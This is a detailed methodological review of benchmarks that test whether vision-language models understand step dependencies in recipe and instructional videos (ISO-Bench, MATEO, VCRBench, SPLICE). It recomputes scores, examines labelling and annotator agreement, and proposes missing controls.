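The human baseline is the closest thing to an independent check on the labels. One person answered 200 of the questions and matched about 98% of the gold labels. This suggests that most of the frames are recognisable, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are right about dependencies, because someone who said "no" to every listed step and "yes" to everything else would also match them.

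### What a midpoint frame hides

A frame from the middle of a step may come too late to show the step's preconditions and too early to show its effects. The frying frame at 87 seconds probably shows breaded chicken in a pan, which is evidence that the cook has already coated it. It can't show whether the oil was hot when the chicken went in. The chicken may also still be raw inside, and later steps need it cooked.

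This matters more when the question is whether the pictured step must come before the written ones, because the viewer needs to know what the pictured step will produce and the frame comes too early to show it. When the question is whether it must come after them, the viewer can sometimes see what the written steps produced, such as the breadcrumbs on the chicken. This difference may partly explain why most of the models did slightly better on "after" questions, a result that Sadana and colleagues attribute to effects being easier to understand.

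Long steps make the problem worse. Zhou and colleagues report that YouCook2 steps last 19.6 seconds on average but range from 1 to 264 seconds. In the longest step, the midpoint comes more than two minutes before the finished result.

A single step can also contain several actions. One YouCook2 caption covers both frying bacon until it is crispy and draining it on a paper towel. Step 4 of the chicken recipe covers flouring, dipping in egg and coating with breadcrumbs, all in 23 seconds. If the midpoint falls on the flouring, the model sees an action that does not depend on mixing the breadcrumbs in step 1, even though the annotated step does. The model could then describe the picture correctly and still get the question wrong.

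Some neighbouring steps may be hard to tell apart. The midpoints of pounding and seasoning are less than ten seconds apart, and a still of either could show hands on raw chicken. With k = 2, the pounding frame is labelled "no" because pounding is in the text, while the proposed label for the seasoning frame is "yes". Two similar pictures would get opposite answers, although neither step has to come after the text.

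Sadana and colleagues examined 100 explanations that GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, gave for wrong answers. In 14 of them, the model treated an action in progress as finished. The paper counts these as the models' mistakes, and some surely are, but a viewer might not be able to tell from a still of chicken in a pan whether the frying is starting or ending. A short clip, or one frame from the start of the step and another from the end, would remove much of this uncertainty. An end frame alone would be ambiguous in a different way, because a plate of breaded chicken could show the end of the coating or the start of the frying.

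People infer the effects an image doesn't show by recognising the step. Once they recognise frying, they know that it produces cooked chicken, whether or not the frame shows it. The picture then gives them the same information as a caption, and they could do the rest of the reasoning about dependencies in words. So even with perfect labels, ISO-Bench would mostly test whether a model can identify a step from a picture and then answer a CaT-Bench question about it, and much less whether it can see that a precondition is satisfied.

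*MATEO* (Roccabruna, Khomyn and Riccardi, 2026) avoids several of these problems by using recipes from a professional Italian website. An editor has already divided each recipe into steps, usually with one action each, and each step comes with a photograph of the action or its result. The benchmark also has a separate answer for pairs of independent steps, assigned only when no path in a human-made dependency graph connects them.

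## ISO-Bench: what the model scores show

None of the ten models that Sadana and colleagues tested in 2025 did well on ISO-Bench. GPT-4o had the best macro F1 when answering directly, 0.57, and OpenAI's o3 had the best with reasoning, 0.62. A coin flip earns 0.50, and one person who answered 200 of the questions scored 0.98. (The paper's text credits the 0.62 to o4-mini, but in the results table it belongs to o3.)

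All ten models were released between 2023 and early 2025 and are now outdated. Nobody seems to have published ISO-Bench scores for later models, so the results below don't show what vision-language models can do at the end of 2026.

| Model | Macro F1, direct | Macro F1, reasoning | Recall "yes" / "no", direct | Recall "yes" / "no", reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | not run | 0.62 | not run | 0.61 / 0.61 |
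| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.72 / 0.43 | 0.67 / 0.52 |
| o4-mini | not run | 0.59 | not run | 0.73 / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.37 / 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.76 / 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.24 | 0.79 / 0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.375 (printed as 0.52) | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.05 | 0.56 / 0.45 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 0.45 (printed as 0.53) | 0.47 | 0.17 / 0.87 | 0.24 / 0.77 |
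| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 small | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.04 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.95 |

### Two wrong averages

Two of the direct scores don't match the numbers beside them in the paper. LLaVA-1.5's F1 scores of 0.66 for "yes" and 0.09 for "no" average 0.375, but the table gives a macro F1 of 0.52. PaliGemma 2's scores of 0.26 and 0.64 average 0.45, but the table gives 0.53.

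The printed figures are close to the F1 calculated from precision and recall after each has been averaged over the two classes. This method can hide a model's strong preference for one answer. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" about 95% of the time, and its F1 of 0.375 is only slightly above the 0.33 for always answering "yes", but the printed 0.52 makes it look better than a coin flip.

### Missing answers

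Some models also left many questions unanswered. The paper doesn't report how many, but precision and recall are enough to estimate it. Recall times the number of items in a class gives the correct answers for that class, and dividing by precision gives all the answers of that kind, right or wrong. For Qwen2.5-VL with reasoning:

- "Yes" answers: 0.37 × 383 / 0.53 ≈ 267
- "No" answers: 0.26 × 381 / 0.56 ≈ 177

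The total is about 444 answers to 764 questions, give or take ten or so because the published figures are rounded. Two other runs also fall well short, Llama 3.2 with reasoning (about 619) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answering directly (about 630). The remaining 15 runs come out between 757 and 771, which is what rounding would produce if the models answered everything. (PaliGemma 2's direct run fits only if its precision for "no" is 0.51. The table has 0.57, which doesn't agree with the F1 in the same row.)

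Sadana and colleagues write that they discarded outputs without a clear "yes" or "no", but Qwen's scores rule this out. If they had scored only the answered questions, the share of correct answers would have to lie both between the two precisions, 0.53 and 0.56, and between the two recalls, 0.26 and 0.37. These ranges don't overlap, so the researchers must have counted missing answers as misses when they calculated recall.

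The likely cause for Qwen is the 120-token limit, which allows roughly 90 English words. Only the final answer counted, so a model that was still describing the picture at token 120 got no credit. The limit doesn't explain Claude's missing direct answers, because a direct answer can be as short as "yes".

Counting only the answers the models gave changes the picture:

| Model | Run with missing answers | Answers given | Correct among them | Correct in the other run |
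|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Reasoning | 444 | 54% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct | 630 | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 | Reasoning | 619 | 52% | 50% |

Qwen's macro F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.39 when it reasoned first, but the answers it gave were as good as before. Claude's rose from 0.48 to 0.54, the largest gain among the proprietary models, and this seems to be because it answered more questions. These comparisons of answer quality are only rough, because the questions a model failed to answer may have been harder or easier than the rest.

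This undermines one of the paper's conclusions. Sadana and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the scores of three open models, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma 2 and Qwen2.5-VL, by 0.02 to 0.16. They suggested that such models learn to describe images rather than to reason across images and text. With the averages corrected, LLaVA and PaliGemma improve with reasoning, and Qwen's drop comes from missing answers. LLaVA's improvement isn't a sign of better reasoning, because the model went from nearly always saying "yes" to answering roughly at random, and got about half the questions right both times.

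The limit probably didn't apply to o3 and o4-mini in the same way. These models generate hidden reasoning before their visible reply. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, an output cap includes the hidden tokens, which may number from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and a model that reaches the cap may return no visible text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. With a cap of 120 tokens, o3 would often have returned nothing, but it seems to have answered almost every question. The comparison between o3 and a model limited to 90 words of reasoning is therefore uneven.

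*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and recommends checking how much format requirements affect scores and validating any program that extracts the answers. For ISO-Bench, reporting the number of unanswered questions beside each score would have exposed the problem.

### Above chance, but not by much

The strongest models score above chance on ISO-Bench, so Sadana and colleagues are slightly too harsh in describing them as near chance. With 764 questions, the standard error of a model's accuracy is about 1.8 percentage points. o3 answered about 61% correctly, six standard errors above 50%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. GPT-4o's direct answers were about 57% correct, four standard errors above 50%. But a model would also score 61% if it knew the answers to 22% of the questions and guessed on the rest.

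LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma 2, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-VL2 were no better than guessing when they answered directly. The order of the top models is uncertain. With reasoning, o3 and GPT-4o are about two points apart, which is less than the 2.5-point standard error that would apply to a difference between two separate samples of this size. Because both models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would be more sensitive, but that requires the individual answers. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger than these figures, because the 764 questions come from only 480 videos and questions from the same video may be similarly difficult.

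The paper gives no error bars, which is normal in the field. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### The lean towards "yes"

When answering directly, GPT-4o answered "yes" to 72% of the questions labelled "yes" and 57% of those labelled "no". Sadana and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards seeing dependencies. Lal and colleagues found a similar pattern with written recipes, where "no" means that two steps are independent.

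In ISO-Bench, however, a "no" picture shows one of the steps already in the text, if the paper's appendix describes the construction correctly. For example, the text might end with rubbing salt and pepper on the chicken, and the picture might show the pounding that came just before. A model that says the pictured step must come after the last one may have failed to recognise the pounding, or recognised it without noticing that it's step 2. It hasn't invented a dependency between independent steps.

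The prompt may also push models towards "yes", because it does not mention that the pictured step may already be on the list. If the list ends with frying and the photo shows chicken in the pan, a model could take the photo as a later moment, when the chicken is nearly done. Misreading the picture or the question in this way would be little evidence of how well the model grasps preconditions.

Of the eight models that answered directly, four said "yes" more often and four said "no" more often. Prompting Llama 3.2 to reason first reversed its default answer. The share of "yes" items it recognised rose from 1% to 71%, but its accuracy barely improved.

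The same issue affects the analysis of distance. Sadana and colleagues expected reasoning to help most when the pictured step is three or more steps from the text, and were surprised that this didn't hold for the GPT models. But if the appendix is right, the correct answer to every distant question is "yes". Reasoning made GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer "yes" less often, which lowered their recall for "yes" by five or six points, while Claude's rose by eleven. A model that answers "yes" less often will do worse on these questions, however well it handles long chains of steps.

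*Chain-of-Procedure* (Chen, Yao et al., 2026) scores models separately on identifying the pictured step and predicting the next one. Splitting ISO-Bench's scores in a similar way would show how many of the false "yes" answers come from failing to match the picture to the list.

### Sorting the wrong answers

To find out why models fail, Sadana and colleagues read 100 explanations that GPT-4o and o3 gave for wrong answers and sorted them into four types:

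| Type | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 62% | The model missed that the pictured step is a precondition or an effect of a written step |
| Grounding | 16% | It confused the pictured step with another step |
| Action in progress | 14% | It treated an unfinished action as finished |
| Perception | 8% | It misidentified objects in the picture |

The score table makes this result hard to accept, which at face value means that the models mostly see well enough and reason badly. Missing a precondition or an effect should lead a model to answer "no" when the label is "yes". With reasoning, GPT-4o wrongly answered "no" about 126 times and "yes" about 183 times, while o3 made about 149 mistakes of each kind. Wrong "no" answers were therefore only 45% of the two models' mistakes, and some of those must belong to the other three error types. A random sample of 100 mistakes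 would be unlikely to contain 62 missed dependencies.

Either the sample wasn't representative or the team used the causal category more broadly than they defined it. The second seems more likely to me. It matters because more than half of the mistakes were on "no" items, which only require matching the picture to the list. Many of these would count as grounding errors if the annotators had known that the pictured step was in the text, so the 16% for grounding may well be too low.

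A more general problem with using explanations as evidence is that a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) examined this in eight open models, including the Qwen2.5-VL 32B that Sadana and colleagues used. The researchers edited one object out of a picture, measured how far the model's answer probabilities moved, and checked whether its explanations mentioned the object. The two measures would correlate strongly if explanations tracked the evidence closely. For explanations written before the answer, as in ISO-Bench, the correlation averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. For explanations written afterwards, it was 0.30 and 0.26.

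In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) planted misleading cues in questions, such as a thicker box around one of two objects in the picture. Models rarely mentioned the visual cues that had changed their answers, and models without special training in reasoning almost never did. Some explanations supported the correct answer but ended with the wrong one. An ISO-Bench annotator could easily put such a case in the causal reasoning category.

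The explanations from o3 are even less direct evidence of how the model reasoned. OpenAI doesn't release its models' raw reasoning through its API, so Sadana and colleagues instead read the short account that o3 wrote in its visible reply.

An explanation can be hard to classify even when it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. If a model mistakes flouring for coating with breadcrumbs, its claims about preconditions will be wrong too, and the annotator has to decide which mistake came first. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) address this by separating each explanation's statements about the picture from its reasoning steps and checking those statements against the image. They point out that models can also reach correct answers from descriptions that don't fit the picture. Sadana and colleagues read only explanations for wrong answers, so their sample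 can't show how often that happened. The 62% figure is best treated as a suggestion about what to investigate.

### What the human score shows

The person who scored 0.98 saw the same goal, steps, picture and question as the models. With 200 questions, the margin of error runs from about 94% to 99%, so the gap between this person and o3 is real. The score also shows that someone else can reach the labelled answers from the same material, so random labelling errors can't be common.

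Agreement between labelers doesn't show that their labels are valid. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability being tested. Two people who sort recipes by length will agree almost perfectly, but that doesn't make length a measure of difficulty. The same is true of two people who only check whether the pictured step is already on the list.

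The high score raises a question about how the person answered. Suppose that in one "yes" item out of ten, the order in the video was merely convenient, like seasoning the chicken after pounding it. Someone who said "yes" only when the order was necessary would then match about 90% of the "yes" labels, but the person matched 98%. That could mean that the annotators had already removed nearly all such items, or that the person, perhaps like the annotators, accepted a sensible order as a required one.

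On questions where the two readings disagree, like the paper's own example of the oven and the garnish, a person who goes by the usual order would say "yes" and one who goes by necessity would say "no". If several people independently said "no" to a few dozen such questions, that would be much better evidence that the benchmark measures dependency.

### Three missing controls

Sadana and colleagues ran every model with both the text and the picture. Three more runs would have made the scores much easier to interpret. They would also have been cheap, since the original experiments cost about $95 in OpenAI and Anthropic fees and used about 15 hours of GPU time.

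The first is a text-only run, which is worth doing because models can answer many questions on some other benchmarks without the images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a well-known test of college-level knowledge with pictures, without seeing the pictures. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-4.1's score fell from 87.0% to 59.6% when the researchers withheld the image. ISO-Bench should do well on this check, but the annotators' rejections could have accidentally introduced a pattern. *Benchmark Designers* recommends a stricter check, which trains a text-only model on part of the test questions and tests whether it can predict the answers to the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning in video, this training raised a small model's score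 by 17.9 points.

A score from a single text-only run can still mislead when the questions have two possible answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 522 visual tasks three times each, without the pictures or videos. The model passed 67 at least once but only 4 every time, so most of the passes were lucky guesses.

Testing models without the written steps would matter more for ISO-Bench, because a model might beat chance just by judging how finished the dish looks. If o3 scored 0.60 on the images alone, its 0.62 with the steps included would be almost no evidence that it can combine pictures with text.

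The last control replaces the picture with a written caption, which YouCook2 and CrossTask already provide for every step. This would distinguish seeing from reasoning far more directly than reading explanations does. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) includes a similar comparison on other tasks. On average, ten models recovered the correct answer 69.5% of the time from an image and 78.7% of the time from a paired description.

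In ISO-Bench, the caption of a "no" picture would repeat a line of the text word for word, so the captions would need rewording to prevent models from answering by matching identical sentences. The exact captions would still be useful as a first test. If "pound the chicken" appears both in the plan and as the step in question, and a model still answers that the step must come after the last one, the error isn't visual. The model has either misinterpreted the question or answered "yes" by default.

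## MATEO: pairs of illustrated recipe steps

In February 2026, Roccabruna and colleagues released MATEO (Multimodal Temporal Execution Order), which uses recipe photographs instead of video frames and has a separate answer for steps that don't depend on each other. They tested every model with the photographs alone, the text alone and both together.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got the best score on MATEO, 0.74. That score can't be compared with o3's 0.62 on ISO-Bench, because the two benchmarks score answers differently. A program that called every pair of steps independent would probably score about 0.61 on MATEO.

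### From recipes to pairs

The 300 recipes come from GialloZafferano, an Italian cooking website whose publisher agreed to release them for research. They have 15.6 steps on average, about twice as many as a YouCook2 video. Each step has text and a photograph, usually taken from above. Some models did worse in Italian than in English, so Roccabruna and colleagues translated the steps into English with Llama 3 8B, a small language model, and checked a sample by hand. The test set has 60 recipes, and the other 240 are for training and validation.

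Native Italian speakers, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, turned each recipe into a dependency graph. They saw all the steps in their original order and drew arrows between them. A step's text can include more than its photograph shows, so they were instructed to judge the order from the part of the text that matches the photograph, or from the photograph if no part matched.

MATEO then labels a pair of steps dependent if an arrow in the graph joins them and independent if no directed path connects them. It leaves out pairs connected only through other steps, such as beating the egg and frying the cutlets. The six-step cutlet recipe would yield five dependent pairs and six independent ones, with the other four left out.

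The test set has 993 dependent and 1,573 independent pairs. Roccabruna and colleagues write that they left out other pairs because comparing all steps would produce 876,096 pairs. That figure is the square of 936, the number of steps in the whole test set, so it includes pairs of steps from different recipes. Judging by the mean and spread of recipe lengths, only about 7,300 pairs are within a single recipe. If the 1,573 are all the independent pairs, about 4,700 of these, nearly two thirds, are indirect dependencies that MATEO doesn't test.

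This probably makes the benchmark easier, because indirect dependencies seem to have caused some of GPT-4o's mistakes on CaT-Bench. Direct dependencies may also be easier to spot in photographs, because the two pictures often show the same bowl or pan at successive stages. A model could answer many questions by checking whether the pictures share an ingredient and, if so, which one looks more finished.

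### Three questions, asked twice

For each pair, the model receives two steps, A and B, and answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to three questions:

1. Must step A be executed before step B?
2. Must step A be executed after step B?
3. Can steps A and B be executed in parallel?

The result counts as "before", "after" or "independent" only if the model answers "yes" to the matching question and "no" to the other two. Any other combination counts as wrong.

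The model then gets the same two steps swapped. If A was heating the oil and B was frying, the right answer changes from "before" to "after". For heating the oil and beating the egg, the answer is "independent" both times. A pair counts as correct only if the model is right in both orders.

This is stricter than the consistency scores in CaT-Bench, which reward a model for giving the same answer twice even if it is wrong. *Lost in Space* (2026), which tests whether models can tell how a camera moved between two pictures, also measures consistency without requiring correct answers. It counts a model as consistent if its answer reverses when the pictures are swapped, which GPT-5's did in 59.7% of cases, against 50% for random answers. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), in which models compare two speech recordings, reports consistency separately from consistent accuracy, which is what MATEO's main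 score measures.

Swapping the steps in MATEO can't make a recipe impossible to follow, as it can in CaT-Bench, because the prompt contains only the two steps. But the model doesn't see the name of the dish or any other steps, whereas the annotators saw the whole recipe. For example, the text "Pour it into the cup" in one of the solved examples doesn't specify what "it" is. A person given only the two steps might therefore miss some of the labels too. The paper reports no human score, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

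### What guessing earns

A model that picked one of the three classes at random each time would be right in both orders for 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the pairs, or 0.11. Other ways of answering without looking at the steps earn very different scores:

| Way of answering | Dependent pairs correct | Independent pairs correct | Accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "before" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| "Yes" or "no" at random to each question | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.02 |
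| A random class each time | 11% | 11% | 0.11 |
| A random class, then the matching one after the swap | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Always "independent" | 0% | 100% | 0.61 |

With the swap, a model that assumes the first step it sees comes first scores zero. Lal and colleagues suspected this shortcut in CaT-Bench. But the swap doesn't penalize a model that always answers "independent", because that answer should stay the same.

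The 0.61 is 1,573 / (1,573 + 993), which assumes that accuracy is the share of all pairs answered correctly. That is the usual meaning, but neither the paper nor the front page of the project's code repository specifies it. If the researchers instead averaged the accuracy on dependent and independent pairs, always answering "independent" would score 0.50. The paper also lists 933 "after" examples, although reversing 993 "before" pairs should give 993. Using 933 would raise the 0.61 to 0.63.

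Roccabruna and colleagues don't report this baseline. If accuracy is pooled, only nine of their 90 prompting scores are above it, eight from GPT-5.1 and one from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The text-only version of a model they trained on MATEO scored 0.61, exactly the score it would get if it never found a dependency. That may be a coincidence, and results for each class would show whether it is.

The strongest models were clearly not using this shortcut. Always answering "independent" gives an F1 of 0 for "before" and 0.76 for "independent". With solved examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.79 for "before" and 0.85 for "independent".

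### Scores by type of input

The table gives each model's best score across five prompts. The last column is its score with both inputs and the bare questions, without any explanation of the classes.

| Model | Pictures only | Text only | Both | Both, bare questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (a fifth of the test set) | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
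| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, trained on MATEO | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.69 | not run |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained the most from having both inputs, scoring ten points higher than with either one alone. With 2,566 pairs, the standard error is about one point, so this gain is too large to be sampling error. The smaller Qwen model gained six points but stayed far below the 0.33 that a consistent guesser would score. Both InternVL models and LLaVA did worse with both inputs than with their better single input.

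GPT-5.1's three-point gain over the pictures alone is less certain. Budget limits meant that the researchers ran it on only a fifth of the test set, about 510 pairs, which puts the standard error at about two points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.66 on the same fifth, so GPT-5.1 is probably the better model. The researchers also switched off GPT-5.1's built-in reasoning to make it follow their own reasoning steps, so its score of 0.74 is not the best it could do. The model dates from November 2025 and is now outdated.

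Roccabruna and colleagues conclude that multimodality is critical for the task, but GPT-5.1 and the trained InternVL model did nearly as well with the pictures alone. In MATEO, the picture and the text describe the same step, so a model can often use whichever it understands better. In ISO-Bench, one step is a picture and the others are text, so the model has to connect them. This makes MATEO a weaker test than ISO-Bench of combining pictures with text, although it is a better test of dependency.

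The text-only scores don't cleanly measure reasoning in words either. The labels refer to the action in the photograph, and when a step's text describes more than that action, the text alone doesn't identify which part is meant. So the trained model's higher score with pictures (0.68) than with text (0.61) doesn't show that it reasons better about pictures. Comparing pictures with short captions of the photographed actions would be fairer.

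### How much the prompt changed

Roccabruna and colleagues tried four prompts besides the bare questions. The first added definitions of the three classes, and the second added both the definitions and three solved examples. The third used chain-of-thought prompting: the model had to write down what each step produces and requires before answering. In the fourth, the model also had to review that reasoning afterwards.

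Adding only definitions to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 0.17 to 0.61 and GPT-5.1 from 0.29 to 0.58 when they had both inputs. A few sentences of instructions can't have given the models new cooking knowledge, so they must have scored low on the bare questions mostly because they misunderstood the task. The best prompt for Qwen2.5-VL-72B included solved examples, while the best for GPT-5.1 had it reason and then review its answer.

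The effect of reasoning is hard to isolate because the two reasoning prompts also changed the answer format. The model named one class instead of answering three questions, so it could no longer lose points for contradictory answers. GPT-5.1's text-only score rose from 0.27 with solved examples to 0.62 with reasoning, and some of that rise may be due to the simpler format.

With reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's F1 for "after" fell from 0.71 to 0.42, while its scores for "before" and "independent" hardly changed. The researchers interpret the low scores for "after" as difficulty reasoning about reversed order, but a model could also correctly infer that A needs the result of B and then name the wrong class. Sorting the wrong answers into "before" and "independent" would help explain these scores, because answering "before" means the model detected a dependency but got its direction wrong.

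Reviewing the answer changed little for the better models. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 98.5% of the time, and the few corrections it made were all correct. LLaVA failed to review its answer or give a final one in 81.6% of cases, so its score of 0.00 with both inputs mostly reflects failure to complete the task.

Training had a clearer effect. InternVL3.5-8B gave consistent answers for 34% of the dependent pairs with its best prompt and 76% after one pass through the training examples.

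### "In parallel" and "in either order"

The third question is probably one reason for the low scores on the bare questions. It asks whether two steps can be done in parallel, but the label records whether they can be done in either order. Suppose a cook with one pan has to toast almonds and fry onions. Either can come first, but the two can't overlap. A literal reader would answer "no" to all three questions, and MATEO would count this as wrong.

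Researchers in automated planning distinguish between steps that can go in either order and steps that can overlap. In *Computational Aspects of Reordering Plans* (Bäckström, 2011), leaving two steps unordered means only that either can go first, and a separate relation lists the pairs that can't overlap. For example, a toy car's top and wheels can go on in either order, but they are fitted at different workstations and the chassis can't be at both at once.

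GPT-5.1's scores on the bare questions suggest that this wording matters. Its F1 was 0.80 for "before" but only 0.39 for "independent". If its part of the test set has the usual mix of pairs, the first score means it called at most about a third of the independent pairs "before", and the second means it got no more than about 30% of them right. For the remaining 40% or so, it must have answered "after" or given no single clear answer, which includes saying "no" three times. The researchers attribute the low scores on this class to a bias towards "before" and "after", but that can explain only part of the problem for GPT-5.1.

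The longer prompts define "parallel" to mean that neither step depends on the other's outcome, so their order is arbitrary. With this definition, GPT-5.1's F1 rose to 0.79 for "independent" but only from 0.80 to 0.82 for "before". This is what you would expect if the model had mainly misunderstood the third question, although the definition could have helped in other ways too.

The definition itself treats frying and turning off the stove as independent, although their order matters. Bäckström covers such cases by calling a step that destroys a condition a threat and not allowing it between the step that creates the condition and the step that needs it.

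Other benchmarks handle overlap more explicitly. *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (Lin, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) asked models for the shortest time a task could take, assuming as many people and tools as needed. That assumption would solve the problem of the single pan, but not that of the toy car, where both steps need the same chassis. *Haste Makes Waste* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a cooking benchmark that separately treats dependencies, steps that need no attention while they run, and shared equipment. Its three annotators agreed well on the equipment (a kappa of 0.86) and on which steps need no attention (0.78), so people can label both reliably when asked about them separately.

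For MATEO, a simpler change would be enough. The third question could ask whether the two steps can be done in either order without changing the result.

### How far to trust the labels

Roccabruna and colleagues report an agreement of 0.85 between annotators, but they measured it on the recipes they used to qualify annotators, not on the 300 in the benchmark. They used MASI, which Passonneau described in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (2006) for tasks where each annotator gives a set of labels. Here, the set for each step would be the later steps its arrows lead to.

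To qualify, people had to annotate two test recipes and score at least 65% against the correct arrows. If the 0.85 covers only those who passed, selection explains part of the agreement, since people who match the same answer key tend to match one another. The researchers acknowledge that the figure may be too high, but don't say whether it is corrected for chance agreement.

The pass mark is low for work that becomes an answer key. Roughly speaking, someone could draw the wrong arrows from a third of the steps and still qualify. Yet the researchers set the mark at the 75th percentile of a trial with 25 other crowdworkers, so about three quarters of them scored below it. They may have been careless or found the drawing tool awkward. Sensible cooks may also disagree about which steps depend on which, in which case a single answer key would be the wrong standard.

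After the test, 54 people annotated 315 recipes in 63 batches of five, with one person per recipe. A batch took about 50 minutes, or ten minutes for each recipe of about 16 steps. The researchers looked for suspicious patterns, such as steps with no arrows and graphs that were a single chain, and discarded 15 recipes.

These checks miss many ordinary mistakes. If an annotator of the cutlet recipe forgot the arrow from coating the cutlets to frying them, every step would still have at least one arrow and the graph would not be a chain. The pair would be labelled "independent", and the labels of other pairs would change too. An "independent" label can therefore mean either that the annotator thought the steps could go in either order or that they forgot an arrow.

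The annotators could just as easily make the opposite mistake of linking independent steps, because they saw the steps in recipe order and could link neighbours out of habit. The guidelines included a warning that the step numbers might not match the dependencies. Still, only about 22% of the pairs within MATEO's test recipes seem to be independent, whereas independent pairs outnumbered dependent ones in the recipes behind CaT-Bench. This difference is a reason to check whether MATEO has too many arrows, though it isn't proof, because the recipes and the way they are divided into steps also differ.

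The trained model's score is little help in judging the labels. Dey and Lal's small models reached 0.95 on CaT-Bench after training, while InternVL3.5-8B reached only 0.69 on MATEO. Some of the gap must come from MATEO's stricter scoring and from the missing context. Inconsistent labels could also contribute, because if each annotator judged differently when one step needs another, training on recipes labelled by other people would not let a model predict the labels perfectly.

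A second annotation of all 60 test recipes would take about ten hours and cost only £96 in wages at the £9.60 an hour that Roccabruna and colleagues paid. They write that they could not afford overlapping annotations because each batch took so long, and that they had trouble finding enough people willing to do the task.

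## VCRBench and SPLICE: putting shuffled video clips in order

Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether a model can put shuffled clips from an instructional video in the right order. In May, Sarkar and Etemad released VCRBench, with 365 videos from CrossTask. In September, Ballout and colleagues released SPLICE, with 3,381 videos from COIN. In both, an answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence matches the video.

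The best model on VCRBench, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 58.0%, while people scored 96.4%. On SPLICE, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 51.1% and people scored 84.9%. Both models are now outdated, and nobody seems to have published scores on either benchmark for models released since early 2025.

### Fifteen valid orders, one gold label

A question about two steps can have "independent" as its right answer, but a model ordering a whole sequence has no way to indicate that two steps could go in either order. It has to guess which one the person in the video did first.

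The six-step cutlet recipe has 15 valid orders, but if a video shows the steps in the listed order, only that order earns a point. Someone who knew every dependency and chose among the valid orders at random would match the video one time in 15, or 6.7%. That is far better than the 0.14% for guessing among all 720 orders, but it would still be reported as a low score. People can do better by following the usual order, or by noticing chopped parsley on the counter while the cutlets fry. Both are good ways to work out what the cook did, but neither requires knowing which steps must come before others.

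Both papers also give partial credit, but this doesn't help much. One measure is the share of clips in the right position. SPLICE adds the longest common subsequence, which is the largest number of clips that appear in the same relative order in the answer and the video. The table shows the scores of four answers, assuming the cook followed the recipe from 1 to 6. The last column counts how many of the recipe's nine dependent pairs are in the wrong order.

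| Answer | Exact match | Right position | Longest common subsequence | Dependencies violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 (parsley first) | No | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| 5, 2, 3, 1, 4, 6 (parsley first, oil later) | No | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 (frying before coating) | No | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 9 |

Scoring by position gives the only answer that ruins the dish more credit than either of the harmless ones. Counting violated dependencies fixes this, since all 15 valid orders get full marks. Accepting only answers with no violations would also keep the score for guessing low, at about 2%. But both methods need a dependency graph for every video, and neither CrossTask nor COIN has one. Sarkar and Etemad instead changed the clips, and Ballout and colleagues removed some of the videos.

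### How VCRBench groups steps

Sarkar and Etemad started from the step times in CrossTask and used wikiHow to identify each procedure's core steps. Curators removed irrelevant segments, such as people talking, and grouped neighbouring steps that didn't depend on each other. The researchers then shuffled the clips and joined them into one video, with a blank, numbered frame before each. The videos cover 12 procedures, such as making lemonade and changing a tyre, and have three to seven clips each (4.2 on average).

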